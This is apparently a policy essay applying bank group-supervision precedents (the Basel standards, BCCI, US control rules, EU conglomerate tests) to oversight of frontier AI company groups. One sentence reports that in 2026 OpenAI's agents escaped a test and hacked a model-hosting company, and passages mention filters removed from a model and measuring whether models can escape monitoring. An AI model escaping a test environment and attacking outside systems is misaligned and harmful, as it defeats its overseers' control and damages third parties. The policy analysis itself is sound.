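Supervisors soon reported much the same thing. At the end of 1994 the Committee set up a working group with the supervisors of offshore financial centres such as the Cayman Islands. The Basle Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) reports the group's findings. Secrecy laws still kept some information from home authorities, and hosts had no common way of judging whether a home authority supervised effectively. Four years after the standards, some banks still fell into gaps between supervisors: branches licensed in one country but run from another, sister banks with the same owners, and banks whose parent was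 an unsupervised holding company, as BCCI's had been.

Supervisors from 140 countries endorsed the working group's 29 recommendations, which included a standard routine for inspections abroad and a checklist for judging a home authority. The checklist covers the authority's powers, such as whether it can find out about dealings between a bank and its sister companies, and its performance, including whether it has a record of taking effective action. Two hosts using the checklist might still disagree about the same country, because a host with few staff of its own needs more from the home authority.

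The working group did not want rating agencies or accounting firms to settle such disagreements by assessing countries, and the Committee would not do it either, for fear of appearing to give a "seal of approval". The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank later took on part of this work. They assess countries against the Core Principles, so governments have to justify any departure from them (Herring, 2017, *International Coordination of Financial Supervision*).

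China offers the best evidence that a host's test can matter. In May 2012 the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), which had about $2.5 trillion in assets, won permission to buy a New York bank with $780 million. The Federal Reserve's *Order Approving Acquisition of Shares of a Bank* (2012) describes how China had strengthened its supervision since creating a banking regulator in 2003. For example, the regulator received capital figures for the whole of ICBC twice a year, and in 2009 it had hosted a meeting of foreign supervisors that American officials attended. The Federal Reserve concluded that ICBC was under comprehensive consolidated supervision. Jones Day's *Federal Reserve Approves First Chinese Acquisition of a U.S. Bank* (2012) notes that the Federal Reserve had never before said this of a Chinese bank, only that the authorities were "actively working" towards such supervision.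 That earlier finding had been enough for Chinese banks to open branches, but Mondaq's *Fed Gives Green Light for Controlling Investments in US Banks* describes the full test as an obstacle to buying American banks outright.

The Federal Reserve made the same finding that week for two other Chinese banks. Each finding applies to a single bank, but Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve CCS Determinations Open Door to Chinese Acquisitions of US Banks* points out that it also affects how the Federal Reserve handles later applications from the same country. A supervisor's good reputation therefore helps all the banks it supervises. It is harder to say how far American rules caused the Chinese reforms, since China had its own reasons for wanting sound banks.

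BCCI's supervisory college was a makeshift arrangement for a group with no lead supervisor. Under Principle 13 of the current Core Principles, the Basel Committee expects the home authority to set up a college for each bank with substantial business abroad, and to include hosts where the bank has a relevant subsidiary or a significant branch. The members share their assessments of the companies they supervise and plan some of their work together. Where the group's size or risk justifies it, the home authority also works with them on plans for a crisis and for winding up the group. Before acting on information from another supervisor, a member should, if possible, consult the supervisor that provided it. Such a college supplements the work of a responsible home authority but cannot replace that authority.

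Colleges and standards work worst when a bank is in trouble. A home authority may hold back bad news because it fears that the news will cause a run or lead a host to seize local assets. Herring gives the example of the Japanese bank Daiwa, where a trader in New York had hidden losses for eleven years. After he confessed, the Japanese authorities waited two months before telling the Americans, although both countries were founding members of the Basel Committee.

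Alford was right that the standards left gaps and bound nobody, but he seems to have underestimated what legislators would do with them. His own later work, *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021), points this way. It traces how fifty years of voluntary cooperation became EU law and eventually produced a supranational supervisor within the European Central Bank. The standards mattered most where a legislature gave some authority the power to say no, and least where they relied on supervisors to be frank with one another.

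### Who could be home and host for AI

No authority yet has the job of supervising a whole technology group for AI safety. Several could take on part of it.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, looks most like a host authority. Under the AI Act, it supervises companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. It can demand documents from these providers, evaluate their models, and call on them to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply. These powers are considerable, but they apply to a model's provider, which may not be the company that runs the group.

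California is home to several of the leading labs, and its law gives the state information about their internal models that a foreign host would struggle to get. Its attorney general can seek penalties from developers that break that law. New York has put its oversight office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, where officials should at least be familiar with the idea of group supervision. The department's predecessor, the state banking department, turned BCCI away in the 1970s under John Heimann. Neither state has authority to examine a parent company and all its affiliates for AI safety.

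The federal government would be the obvious home authority for an American group, but its arrangements are the least settled. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Practice has been less voluntary: according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), when Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. In November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose how the framework worked (*Trump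 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The government can therefore stop a model, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has staff who can test one. But no agency has a continuing duty to know what a group is doing. A foreign authority applying the 1992 test to the United States would have trouble finding rules to assess.

### A FINRA for frontier AI

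One proposal for filling this gap draws on brokerage regulation rather than bank supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Firms must belong to it and fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, can overrule it.

Mark Thomas, a recent law graduate, proposed something similar for AI in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a standards body to be set up before the end of the year. By the end of July, the White House was reviewing a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

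In the version Thomas set out in July, a developer could deploy a model, even internally, only after it passed the body's safety tests. Its staff would also audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. A government supervisor, which he would build out of CAISI, would approve the rules and could write its own if the industry failed to act. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. His earlier proposal, as summarised in *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, gave every member firm a seat on the board. He now prefers that members elect their representatives, partly so that no single firm can push through rules that suit itself.

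He gives good reasons to think such a body would be quicker and more expert than an ordinary agency. It could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would hardly allow for civil servants. The usual worry is that the industry would capture it. His independent majority and government veto are sensible precautions, but how well they would work depends a good deal on who the governors are.

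Group supervision raises another problem, because the new body's members would be developers. In the example group, Lab would be a member, and possibly Platform, since it holds a copy of the model. Cloud would help pay for the body, because Thomas would charge companies that supply computing power. Parent would have no obligations to it. Brokerage regulation once had the same gap. Herring cites research showing that before 2004 nobody oversaw the holding companies that owned the largest American brokerage firms, although the firms themselves were regulated. Copying FINRA would not by itself create a home authority for the group, so the statute would also have to give the new body, or the agency above it, some authority over parents.

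Thomas would forbid cloud companies and resellers to offer a foreign model in the United States until the new body had certified it, which would make the United States a host with the power to refuse. In the long run he favours Google's idea that each country should test its own firms' models and accept the others' approvals. This resembles home supervision in banking, and it carries the risk that the Bank of England took by relying on Luxembourg. A country that accepts foreign approvals needs a way to check the authority that gives them, and the right to stop accepting them.

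An international agreement could supply such a check. In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his government will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Such an agreement would still need something like the Concordat's division of work to settle which country should check which group.

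Banking had advantages that AI lacks. Herring observes that when the Basel Committee began, a dozen countries accounted for about 90% of international banking, and all of them already regulated bank capital. Frontier AI is concentrated in even fewer countries, which helps. But governments do not agree about AI's main danger or what would reduce it, and Herring makes a discouraging comparison with public health, where countries took nearly a century to cooperate fully against contagious disease. They could exchange information early on, but they could not act jointly until they agreed on what would work.

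### The example group in Europe

Suppose Parent is an American company, Lab sells access to its model in the EU, and Platform offers its altered version there too. The AI Office has heard that Platform removed the filters. It wants to know who in the group holds copies of the model, who approved the change and whether anyone tested the result.

The AI Office can put these questions to Lab, which provides the original model. Lab could probably answer the first, and the Office could argue that it needs the answer to judge whether Lab is managing the model's risks. It could put the others to Platform if Platform's changes make it a provider as well. But if the decision was Parent's, the best evidence is in Parent's files, and the AI Act gives the Office no general power to examine a company just because it controls a provider. Asking the representative that a non-EU provider must appoint in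 Europe would not help much either, because the representative is likely to know only what Lab has passed on. California could ask Lab for its safety framework, and the federal government could threaten the group with export controls, but neither has a regular procedure for getting a full account.

Bank regulators have made market access depend on group-level answers in at least two ways. Each suggests a rule the EU might adopt for AI, though applying these rules outside banking is an inference.

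In one precedent from the early 2000s, European authorities worried that nobody supervised the big American investment banks as groups. According to Herring, they threatened to make the five largest form holding companies in Europe unless a competent authority took on consolidated supervision. The SEC, which had never done such work, persuaded the EU that it was competent, and in 2004 the five banks volunteered for its supervision. The threat created a group supervisor where there had been none, but not a good one. The banks had more capital than the new rules required and quickly borrowed more, although scholars disagree about how much the rules were to blame. Lehman Brothers, one of the five, went bankrupt in 2008.

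The EU could likewise tell the US government that American groups may sell frontier models in Europe only if an American authority supervises each group as a whole. At present this would shut out every American lab, so the EU would need an exception for countries that are "actively working" on the problem. It would also have to judge the resulting supervisor more carefully than it judged the SEC. Threatening to require a European holding company would be less effective than it was with banks. A bank's European holding company can have its own capital, available to European creditors if the parent fails. But an American AI company could put its European sales offices under a new company in Dublin while the model, the researchers and the decision-making all remained in California.

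ICBC's purchase in New York suggests a more direct approach. ICBC's controlling shareholders, two investment companies owned by the Chinese state, had to apply along with the bank. According to the Federal Reserve, all three promised to provide information about their own operations and those of their affiliates, as far as the law allowed, and to help obtain any necessary waivers. So a host can get commitments from a foreign parent, even one owned by a foreign government, if the parent wants something the host can withhold. The EU could require Parent to promise to answer questions about any company in the group that holds Lab's model, whether or not the United States ever creates a group supervisor. This would need new legislation, because a provider does not need a licence to put a general-purpose model on the European market.

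The strength of the threat would depend on what the EU proposed to withhold. If Lab earns a quarter of its $300 million revenue in Europe, losing that market would cost it $75 million a year, and Parent might prefer that to opening its files. If Cloud also earns a quarter of its revenue there, its European revenue is $5 billion. A rule that no company in the group may offer Lab's model in Europe until Parent answers would affect whatever part of that $5 billion depends on the model. Closing Cloud's whole European business over a question about Lab would be a much bigger threat, but much harder to defend as proportionate.

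American secrecy could obstruct supervision, as bank secrecy did in the 1980s. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests, and Parent might truthfully say that the law forbids it to share some results. Under the 1995 directive, a European authority would have to refuse to authorise a bank if a law covering its foreign affiliates prevented supervision. Applied strictly to AI, that rule would bar the models whose dangers most concern the American government. The EU might do better to rely on an American authority's assurances about the secret tests and insist on direct answers about who has the model and who can change it.

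Even if the EU were willing to carry out a refusal, it would protect Europeans less than a refusal does in banking. A bank without a licence cannot take deposits from the public, so local savers are fairly safe from its failure. If the EU shuts out Lab's model, the model still exists in California, where someone could steal it or use it to attack computers in Europe. The EU would lose the product but still face much of the risk, so its power to refuse would be most useful if Parent answered before the EU had to exercise it.

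## Which companies count as part of the group

A group supervisor needs a rule for deciding which companies belong to the group. Bank law mostly combines a control test, which identifies the companies that one owner can direct, with a threshold that leaves out groups doing too little financial business to justify group supervision. The AI statutes contain both, but legislators have used them mainly to decide whether a developer is large, rather than which of its sister companies a supervisor may examine.

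### Control in American bank law

Under the US Bank Holding Company Act, one company controls another if any of these is true:

- It owns, controls or can vote at least 25% of any class of the other company's voting shares.
- It controls the election of most of the other company's directors.
- It exercises a "controlling influence" over the other company's management or policies.

A company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company. It must accept examinations by the Federal Reserve, report regularly, meet capital requirements and restrict its other business. These obligations have always given investors a reason to stop just short of control.

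The original 1956 Act contained only the first two tests and applied only to companies with at least two banks. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) explains that Congress added the third test in 1970 because a company could direct a bank's affairs without meeting either of the first two. Congress also extended the Act to owners of a single bank that year.

Under the third test, an investor can have a controlling influence without being able to get its way on any particular matter. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank" was enough. The Federal Reserve considered the investor's shares, its seats on the board, its contracts with the company and whether other large shareholders could resist it. This approach covered arrangements designed to avoid a finding of control, but investors often could not tell in advance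 whether they had control.

In 2020 the Federal Reserve therefore published a set of presumptions about when an investor controls a company, which set the main limits an investor must respect. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2020), as an investor's stake in a company grows, its other ties to the company must shrink, or the Federal Reserve will presume control.

| Investor's share of votes | Seats on the board | Business dealings, as a share of the company's revenue or expenses | Shared managers |
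|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Under half | No limit | No limit |
| 5% to under 10% | Under a quarter | Under 10% | One, but not the chief executive |
| 10% to under 15% | Under a quarter | Under 5% | One, but not the chief executive |
| 15% to under 25% | Under a quarter | Under 2% | None |

Covington's *The Federal Reserve’s Final Control Rule* (2020) gives the two strictest limits on business dealings, which matter most for AI. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Adopts Final Rule for Determining Control*, an investor with a third of a company's total equity also triggers the presumption of control at every level of voting power, including very low ones. The company can contest a presumption at a hearing. The Federal Reserve can still find control where no presumption applies, though it does not generally expect to.

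Parent's 30% stake in Startup exceeds the 25% threshold, so if the shares carry votes, Parent would count as controlling Startup under bank law. Suppose Parent cuts its stake to 24%. Startup spends $50 million a year, including $10 million on computing power from Cloud. That 20% share of expenses is ten times the limit for a 24% stake, so the Federal Reserve would presume that Parent was still in control. To avoid this presumption, Parent would have to cut its stake below 5% or let Startup buy nearly all its computing power elsewhere.

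Microsoft and OpenAI have ties of this kind. Microsoft sold OpenAI computing power and held about 27% of the company after it restructured in October 2025. If that stake carried a proportional share of the votes, the banking test would put OpenAI in Microsoft's group.

It is doubtful that AI law should go that far. Several commenters told the Federal Reserve that its thresholds were already too low and would discourage banks from investing in technology start-ups. The Federal Reserve kept them, relying on its long practice and on the purposes of the Act, which are to ensure that a bank's owners are financially sound and competent and to keep commercial companies from controlling banks. AI legislators have nothing comparable to the second aim, so there is no strong reason to copy the 25% figure. The presumptions about business dealings seem more useful, since a lab that depends on one investor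 for its computing power may find it hard to refuse that investor a copy of its model.

### How far up the chain

A control test sets no upper limit on the group, because every parent may have a parent of its own. The Basel Committee's capital framework sets one by extending consolidation up to any holding company that is the parent of a banking group, meaning a group that engages predominantly in banking. The framework can leave out a holding company above that level if it is not considered the parent of a banking group.

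Suppose the bank's parent also owns a supermarket chain, but holds the bank and the leasing company through Finance Holdings, a company that does nothing else. The consolidation includes Finance Holdings' accounts, but may exclude the parent's if most of its business is selling groceries. The framework also applies again at each lower level where there is an internationally active bank, so that a group cannot satisfy the rules at the top while one of its banks is short of capital.

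The EU's Financial Conglomerates Directive of 2002, which provides extra supervision for groups that combine insurance with banking or investment services, has a numerical version of "predominantly". It covers a group headed by an unregulated company only if financial companies account for more than 40% of the group's total balance sheet. If a regulated firm heads the group, the amount of commercial business in the group does not affect whether it is covered.

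Both sides of the financial business must also be significant. For each side, supervisors average its share of the group's financial assets and its share of the group's capital requirements, and the result must exceed 10%. Alternatively, the smaller side must have more than €6 billion of assets. A group already under supervision remains so for three years unless it falls below lower limits of 35% and 8%, so it does not move in and out of supervision with every change in its accounts.

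Suppose an unregulated company owns a bank and an insurer with €50 billion of assets between them, and shops and factories with €100 billion. Financial companies make up a third of the balance sheet, so the group is outside the directive. If it sells €30 billion of factories and returns the money to shareholders, the proportion rises to nearly 42% and the group is inside, although the bank and the insurer have not changed. Supervisors can agree to use income instead of assets, but income would also measure how important finance is to the group rather than how much harm the group could do to the financial system.

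### Groups outside the perimeter

A group can also avoid these rules by not owning the kind of company that triggers them. *Neo-conglomerates and EU regulatory perimeter challenges*, a paper by Athanassiou, Czák-Ludwig and Di Gabriele published by the European Central Bank, describes large technology-based groups that offer payments, loans, investments and crypto-assets to millions of Europeans. These "neo-conglomerates" typically contain no bank, insurer or investment firm, so the rules for consolidated or conglomerate supervision, including the percentage tests, do not apply. They often hold lighter licences, whose capital rules apply to one company at a time, and crypto lending needs no licence at all.

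Another method is white labelling, in which one company sells a partner's financial product under its own brand. The partner has the licence, while the seller has the customers and much of the information about them. Athanassiou and colleagues acknowledge that this can be efficient and do not accuse the groups in their case studies of wrongdoing. But a supervisor who sees the partner's business clearly may know little about the seller's, and even an honest group can build up risks that nobody assesses as a whole. Athanassiou and colleagues favour some form of group-wide supervision for the largest of these groups.

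In an AI version of white labelling, Platform could modify Lab's model and offer it to the public under Platform's own name, while the law regarded only Lab as a developer.

### What California's statute covers

California's definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, describe an affiliate much as bank law does, but they set no ownership percentage and do not define control. A court would probably borrow from other areas of law, where control usually means the power to direct a company's management and policies. A 30% stake and one board seat might or might not give an investor that power.

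The answer makes no difference for Lab. Its own revenue of $300 million is below the $500 million threshold, but adding Cloud's $20 billion puts it far above. Lab is therefore a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework. Without affiliates, it would still be a "frontier developer" and have lighter duties, such as publishing a report with each new frontier model and telling the state about serious incidents.

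Suppose Startup trains its own frontier model and earns $40 million a year. If Parent controls Startup, the whole group's revenue makes Startup a large developer. Otherwise, Startup has only the lighter duties. Its obligations would depend on how a court read its agreement with an investor, and its lawyers could not be sure of that reading beforehand.

The statute adds up affiliates' revenue but not their computing power. A frontier model is one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). A frontier developer is a person who has used that much, or intends to. Suppose Lab carries out the first stage of training with 8 × 10^25 operations and Platform completes it with 4 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 and would seem to be a frontier model. Yet neither company used enough to be a frontier developer, so on a literal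 reading nobody has any duties. A court might well reject that reading if the group had divided the work on purpose. The legislature could have removed the doubt by repeating the phrase it used for revenue, "together with its affiliates".

It is similarly unclear whether Lab "deploys" its model when it gives it to Platform. Deploying a model means making it available to a "third party", and the definitions do not settle whether a sister company is one. If it is, Lab has deployed the model and must publish its report. If not, the transfer looks more like internal use, which Lab must cover in the summaries it sends to the state. Lab might also rely on an exception for giving a model to someone primarily for development, since Platform plans to train it further. On any of these readings, the duties belong to Lab. Platform, which removed the filters, probably has none, because its own training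 used only a small fraction of 10^26 operations.

Even a company that the law plainly covers may not have to report an incident. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state did not consider this serious enough to require a report under the law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising, because the law counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and most other harm only if it results from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI had opposed the law, but it then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Bringing Platform into the group would achieve little if the group still did not have to report incidents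 like this.

California may still change which companies it covers. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists this choice among the decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

### New York and the European Union

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. The amended version instead uses California's revenue test, which includes affiliates' revenue, so Cloud's revenue now counts in New York. The duties still fall on the developer. Cloud, for example, could run Lab's model on its machines without filing a disclosure statement.

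The EU's AI Act has no group test for general-purpose models. It places duties on the "provider", the person that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations.

A company that alters someone else's model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Suppose Lab used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and Platform added 10^24. A third of Lab's figure is 4 × 10^25, so Platform is far below the threshold, and removing the filters took almost no computing power. Platform would be the provider of an AI system built on the model, with duties that depend on what the system is for. The computing-power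 test may be a fair guide to whether Platform has made the model more capable, but it is a poor guide to whether the model is now less safe.

The words "has one developed" give a group some choice over which company is the provider. Parent could commission a model from Lab and sell it under Parent's brand, which would make Parent the provider. Or the group could sell it under the name of a small subsidiary with few staff and little money. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not change this. It details how providers can meet their duties, but a provider's signature does not bind its parent or sister companies.

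### The tests on the example group

Applying the banking tests to the example group means treating frontier AI, instead of banking or finance, as the regulated business. This is a rough inference. The table assumes that every share carries one vote, that Lab trained its model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and that Platform added 10^24. It also uses revenue in place of assets.

| Test | Inside the group | Only adds to size | Owes duties |
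|---|---|---|---|
| US bank control test | All five companies | None | Lab, and Parent as its holding company |
| Basel consolidation | Lab | None | Lab |
| EU 40% test | Lab, without the rest of the group | None | Lab |
| California and New York | Parent, Lab, Cloud and Platform; Startup if Parent controls it | Every affiliate of Lab | Lab |
| EU AI Act | No group test | None | Lab for the model; Platform for its own system |

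Lab earns at most 1.5% of the group's revenue. For the group to pass a 40% test, Lab would have to earn more than $13 billion a year, even if Platform earned nothing and Cloud's revenue stayed the same. Such a test would exclude nearly every large technology company that owned a small lab, although these groups are unusually well equipped to spread the lab's model. The American control test is too broad, because it includes Startup, which may never have seen the model, on the same terms as Platform, which has altered it.

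In California and New York, most companies in the group affect Lab's obligations but have none of their own. That is reasonable if the purpose of counting revenue is to find developers that can afford to comply, but it does not help a supervisor find out what Platform did with the model.

### Regulating the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company rather than on its models. Their sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that frontier companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models do, and are easier for legislators without technical training to follow. A high threshold also exempts small firms.

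Once a company is covered, its regulator does not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, as a regulator of individual models must. That decision is hard when developers constantly adjust and combine their models. The company's regulator could instead require regular reports on dangerous capabilities in any model the company is training, storing or deploying, and an extra report whenever the company makes a decision that seriously increases the risk.

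The obvious way to evade a spending test is to divide the spending among affiliates. Suppose Lab spends $1.2 billion a year on research, and Parent moves $500 million of that to a new subsidiary, Lab Two. Neither company now spends $1 billion. The sample wording refers to an "individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates, so both companies might not be covered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be easy to spot. They cite banking's common-control tests and cases in which American courts have combined related companies in a bankruptcy or treated them as a single employer in a labour dispute. A common-control test in the statute would be enough to deal with Lab Two. Parent owns all of both companies, so a regulator would add their spending together and reach $1.2 billion again.

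Their reply is weaker where ownership is partial. Congress took 14 years to add controlling influence to the two numerical tests for banks, and the Federal Reserve took another 50 to produce its detailed presumptions. Supervisors can also lack authority over arrangements they have identified. They can see the neo-conglomerates clearly, but the law doesn't let them supervise those groups as a whole. An AI statute that relied on spending would need its own control test from the start, and a regulator authorized to consider contracts and computing power as well as shares.

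Ball and Ramakrishnan are more troubled by the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, which small companies could train cheaply. They think the largest developers would still need supervision in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

The case for attaching duties to models is strongest here, because the danger goes wherever a copy of the model goes. A law requiring anyone who held, altered or released a sufficiently dangerous model to keep certain safeguards would apply directly to Platform, and to Startup if it received a copy. Nobody would have to decide whether 30% of the shares amounted to control. The law would also cover a customer outside the group, which no control test can do, and companies could not avoid it by moving staff or budgets between subsidiaries.

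It is difficult to specify which models should trigger the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if duties begin when a developer finds a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Legislators have therefore mostly relied on the computing power used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends such thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve tests and risk assessments. The results would help determine what precautions the developer must take, and regulators would update the thresholds and add other measures over time.

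Even a first filter requires counting the operations, and there is no agreed way to do this. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing power used to produce artificial training data. Counting is harder in a group. If Lab's large model generates the data that Platform uses to train a small one, a regulator must decide whether the operations used to generate it count and which company they belong to.

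### Compute thresholds in 2026

A fixed threshold tends to cover more models every year as computing power becomes cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

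The latest evidence suggests that a high compute threshold can also miss important models. Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on 4 December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records. The forum user backslashN writes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26.

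So most of these Claude models are not "frontier models" in California's sense, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the law's compute threshold, but the framework the law requires only has to cover models above that threshold. Outsiders can't easily check which models those are. The commenter on backslashN's post first guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, then lowered the estimate after Anthropic's statement.

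If Lab trained nothing above 8 × 10^25 operations, Lab and the rest of its group would fall outside the California law. Lab would not be a frontier developer, and Cloud's $20 billion of revenue would not matter, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have passed the computing test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would still cover Lab, which spends $1.2 billion a year, as would the EU's lower computing threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, so the European rule depends less on one number.

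This changed because developers have found other ways to improve models. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, accounted for 90% to 99% of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on later stages and on techniques such as distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Regulators often don't count the computing power used for these techniques.

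OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring pretraining loss instead, which indicates how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He meant it as a basis for voluntary limits by labs, but a legislator might use it as a trigger. Anthropic's data suggest that it would share some of the weaknesses of computing power. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because the later training had improved. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from rewards and which has its own risks.

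Anthropic would rather combine several measures: what the finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much of the work on new models AI already does. Independent evaluators would have access to the labs' internal work. These are probably better measures of danger, but they would be a poor test of which companies the law covers. A regulator needs authority over a company before it can send evaluators in, so that authority cannot depend on what they find.

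This is a good reason to use the company test first and the model test second. The law could bring a group under supervision if the total AI spending of all companies under common control passed a certain figure. Within the group, a company's duties would depend on its access to the model. Lab and Platform would have the most duties, because each can alter a copy. Cloud would have to keep records of who runs the model on its machines. Startup would only need to be on the supervisor's list of companies until it received a copy. The duties that came with the copy would remain even if Parent then sold its shares in Startup.

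## Inspecting the group and measuring its risk

Once a supervisor knows which companies belong to a group, it has to find out what they are doing and decide whether the group as a whole is taking too much risk. Bank supervisors use reports, inspections and permanent teams to find out what the companies are doing. They judge much of the risk by comparing the group's capital with the amount the rules require. An AI supervisor could probably copy the inspections, but it has no measure like capital that it can add up across the group. Bank supervisors have a similar problem when a bank belongs to a group that makes steel or sells groceries.

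### Reports and inspections

Banks send their supervisors regular returns, separate from their published accounts. Under the current Core Principles, as reproduced by the regulatory information service Better Regulation, the supervisor collects these returns on both a solo and a consolidated basis. It must also verify them independently, through on-site examinations or outside experts. Without verification, a supervisor responsible for the whole of BCCI might only have added up false figures.

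Information about a foreign office can reach the home authority through the bank's head office or through the host authority. In its 1996 report on cross-border banking, the Basle Committee wanted both routes to be open. The bank's managers decide what head office passes on, so the home authority can compare it with the host's information. The Committee was more cautious about depositors' names, which it said a home authority does not routinely need and should get only in exceptional cases, for a specific supervisory purpose and in strict confidence. An AI supervisor could adopt much the same rule for the identities of people who use a lab's models.

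Supervisors find it harder to get information about companies that nobody regulates. The Tripartite Group's *The Supervision of Financial Conglomerates* (1995), written by 26 bank, securities and insurance regulators, called this a fundamental problem. The regulators wanted a group's supervisors to appoint a "convenor", or lead supervisor, to gather information on all its companies, but admitted that the convenor might have no authority to demand it. The convenor would then probably have to get information about an unregulated company from the regulated company linked to it. The regulators also wanted one audit firm to give supervisors a view of the whole group, which nobody had provided for BCCI until the late 1980s.

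The Tripartite Group thought supervisors could ask unregulated companies too many questions. If a supervisor appears to be watching a company, the company's managers and the people who deal with it may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Supervisors should therefore collect only information relevant to the health of the regulated companies. In the example group, Cloud's customers might wrongly assume that an AI supervisor had approved Cloud's security. The supervisor could reduce this danger by asking Cloud only about Lab's models and the chips that train and run them.

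### A team for each bank

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises bank holding companies. The New York Fed assigns a separate team to each of the largest companies. In 2014 these teams had 8 to 21 members, averaging 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, added nine more people on average.

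The head of the team deals with the firm's chief executive and board. Other team members follow the firm's finances, its main lines of business, or matters such as how it pays its staff and what would happen if it failed. For years the teams had offices inside the firms, which gave them easy access to senior managers and internal systems.

Before 2011, the risk specialists moved from firm to firm as projects required. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed assigned many of them to one firm for long periods. The share who spent at least two-thirds of their time on a single firm rose from under 5% to over 30%. The New York Fed wanted its teams to understand how each firm made money and what risks its strategy created, as well as whether its controls worked.

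Team members normally have to move on within five years, partly so that they do not adopt the firm's point of view. The heads of teams at the largest firms have stayed for an average of only 2.3 years, which must limit how well they get to know a complicated group.

The bank, not the supervisor's teams, is responsible for identifying and managing its risks. The supervisor checks that the bank has strong processes for doing so. It also makes its own assessment of the bank's capital and ability to pay what it owes on time.

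Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2016), in *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, found that supervisors spend more hours on larger banks, but that the hours grow more slowly than the bank's size. They also found that supervisors move hours between banks at times of stress, which suggests that supervisors are short of staff.

### Capital counted twice

A supervisor can have accurate reports from every bank in a group and still misjudge the group's strength. Suppose a parent bank raises $100 million from outside shareholders and spends it on all the shares of a new subsidiary bank. Both banks then report $100 million of capital, although the subsidiary's came from the parent. Each bank has lent $1 billion, and we assume for simplicity that the rules require capital equal to 8% of loans.

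| $ million | Parent bank | Subsidiary bank | Consolidated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Shares in subsidiary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Deposits | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Capital | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capital required | 80 | 80 | 160 |
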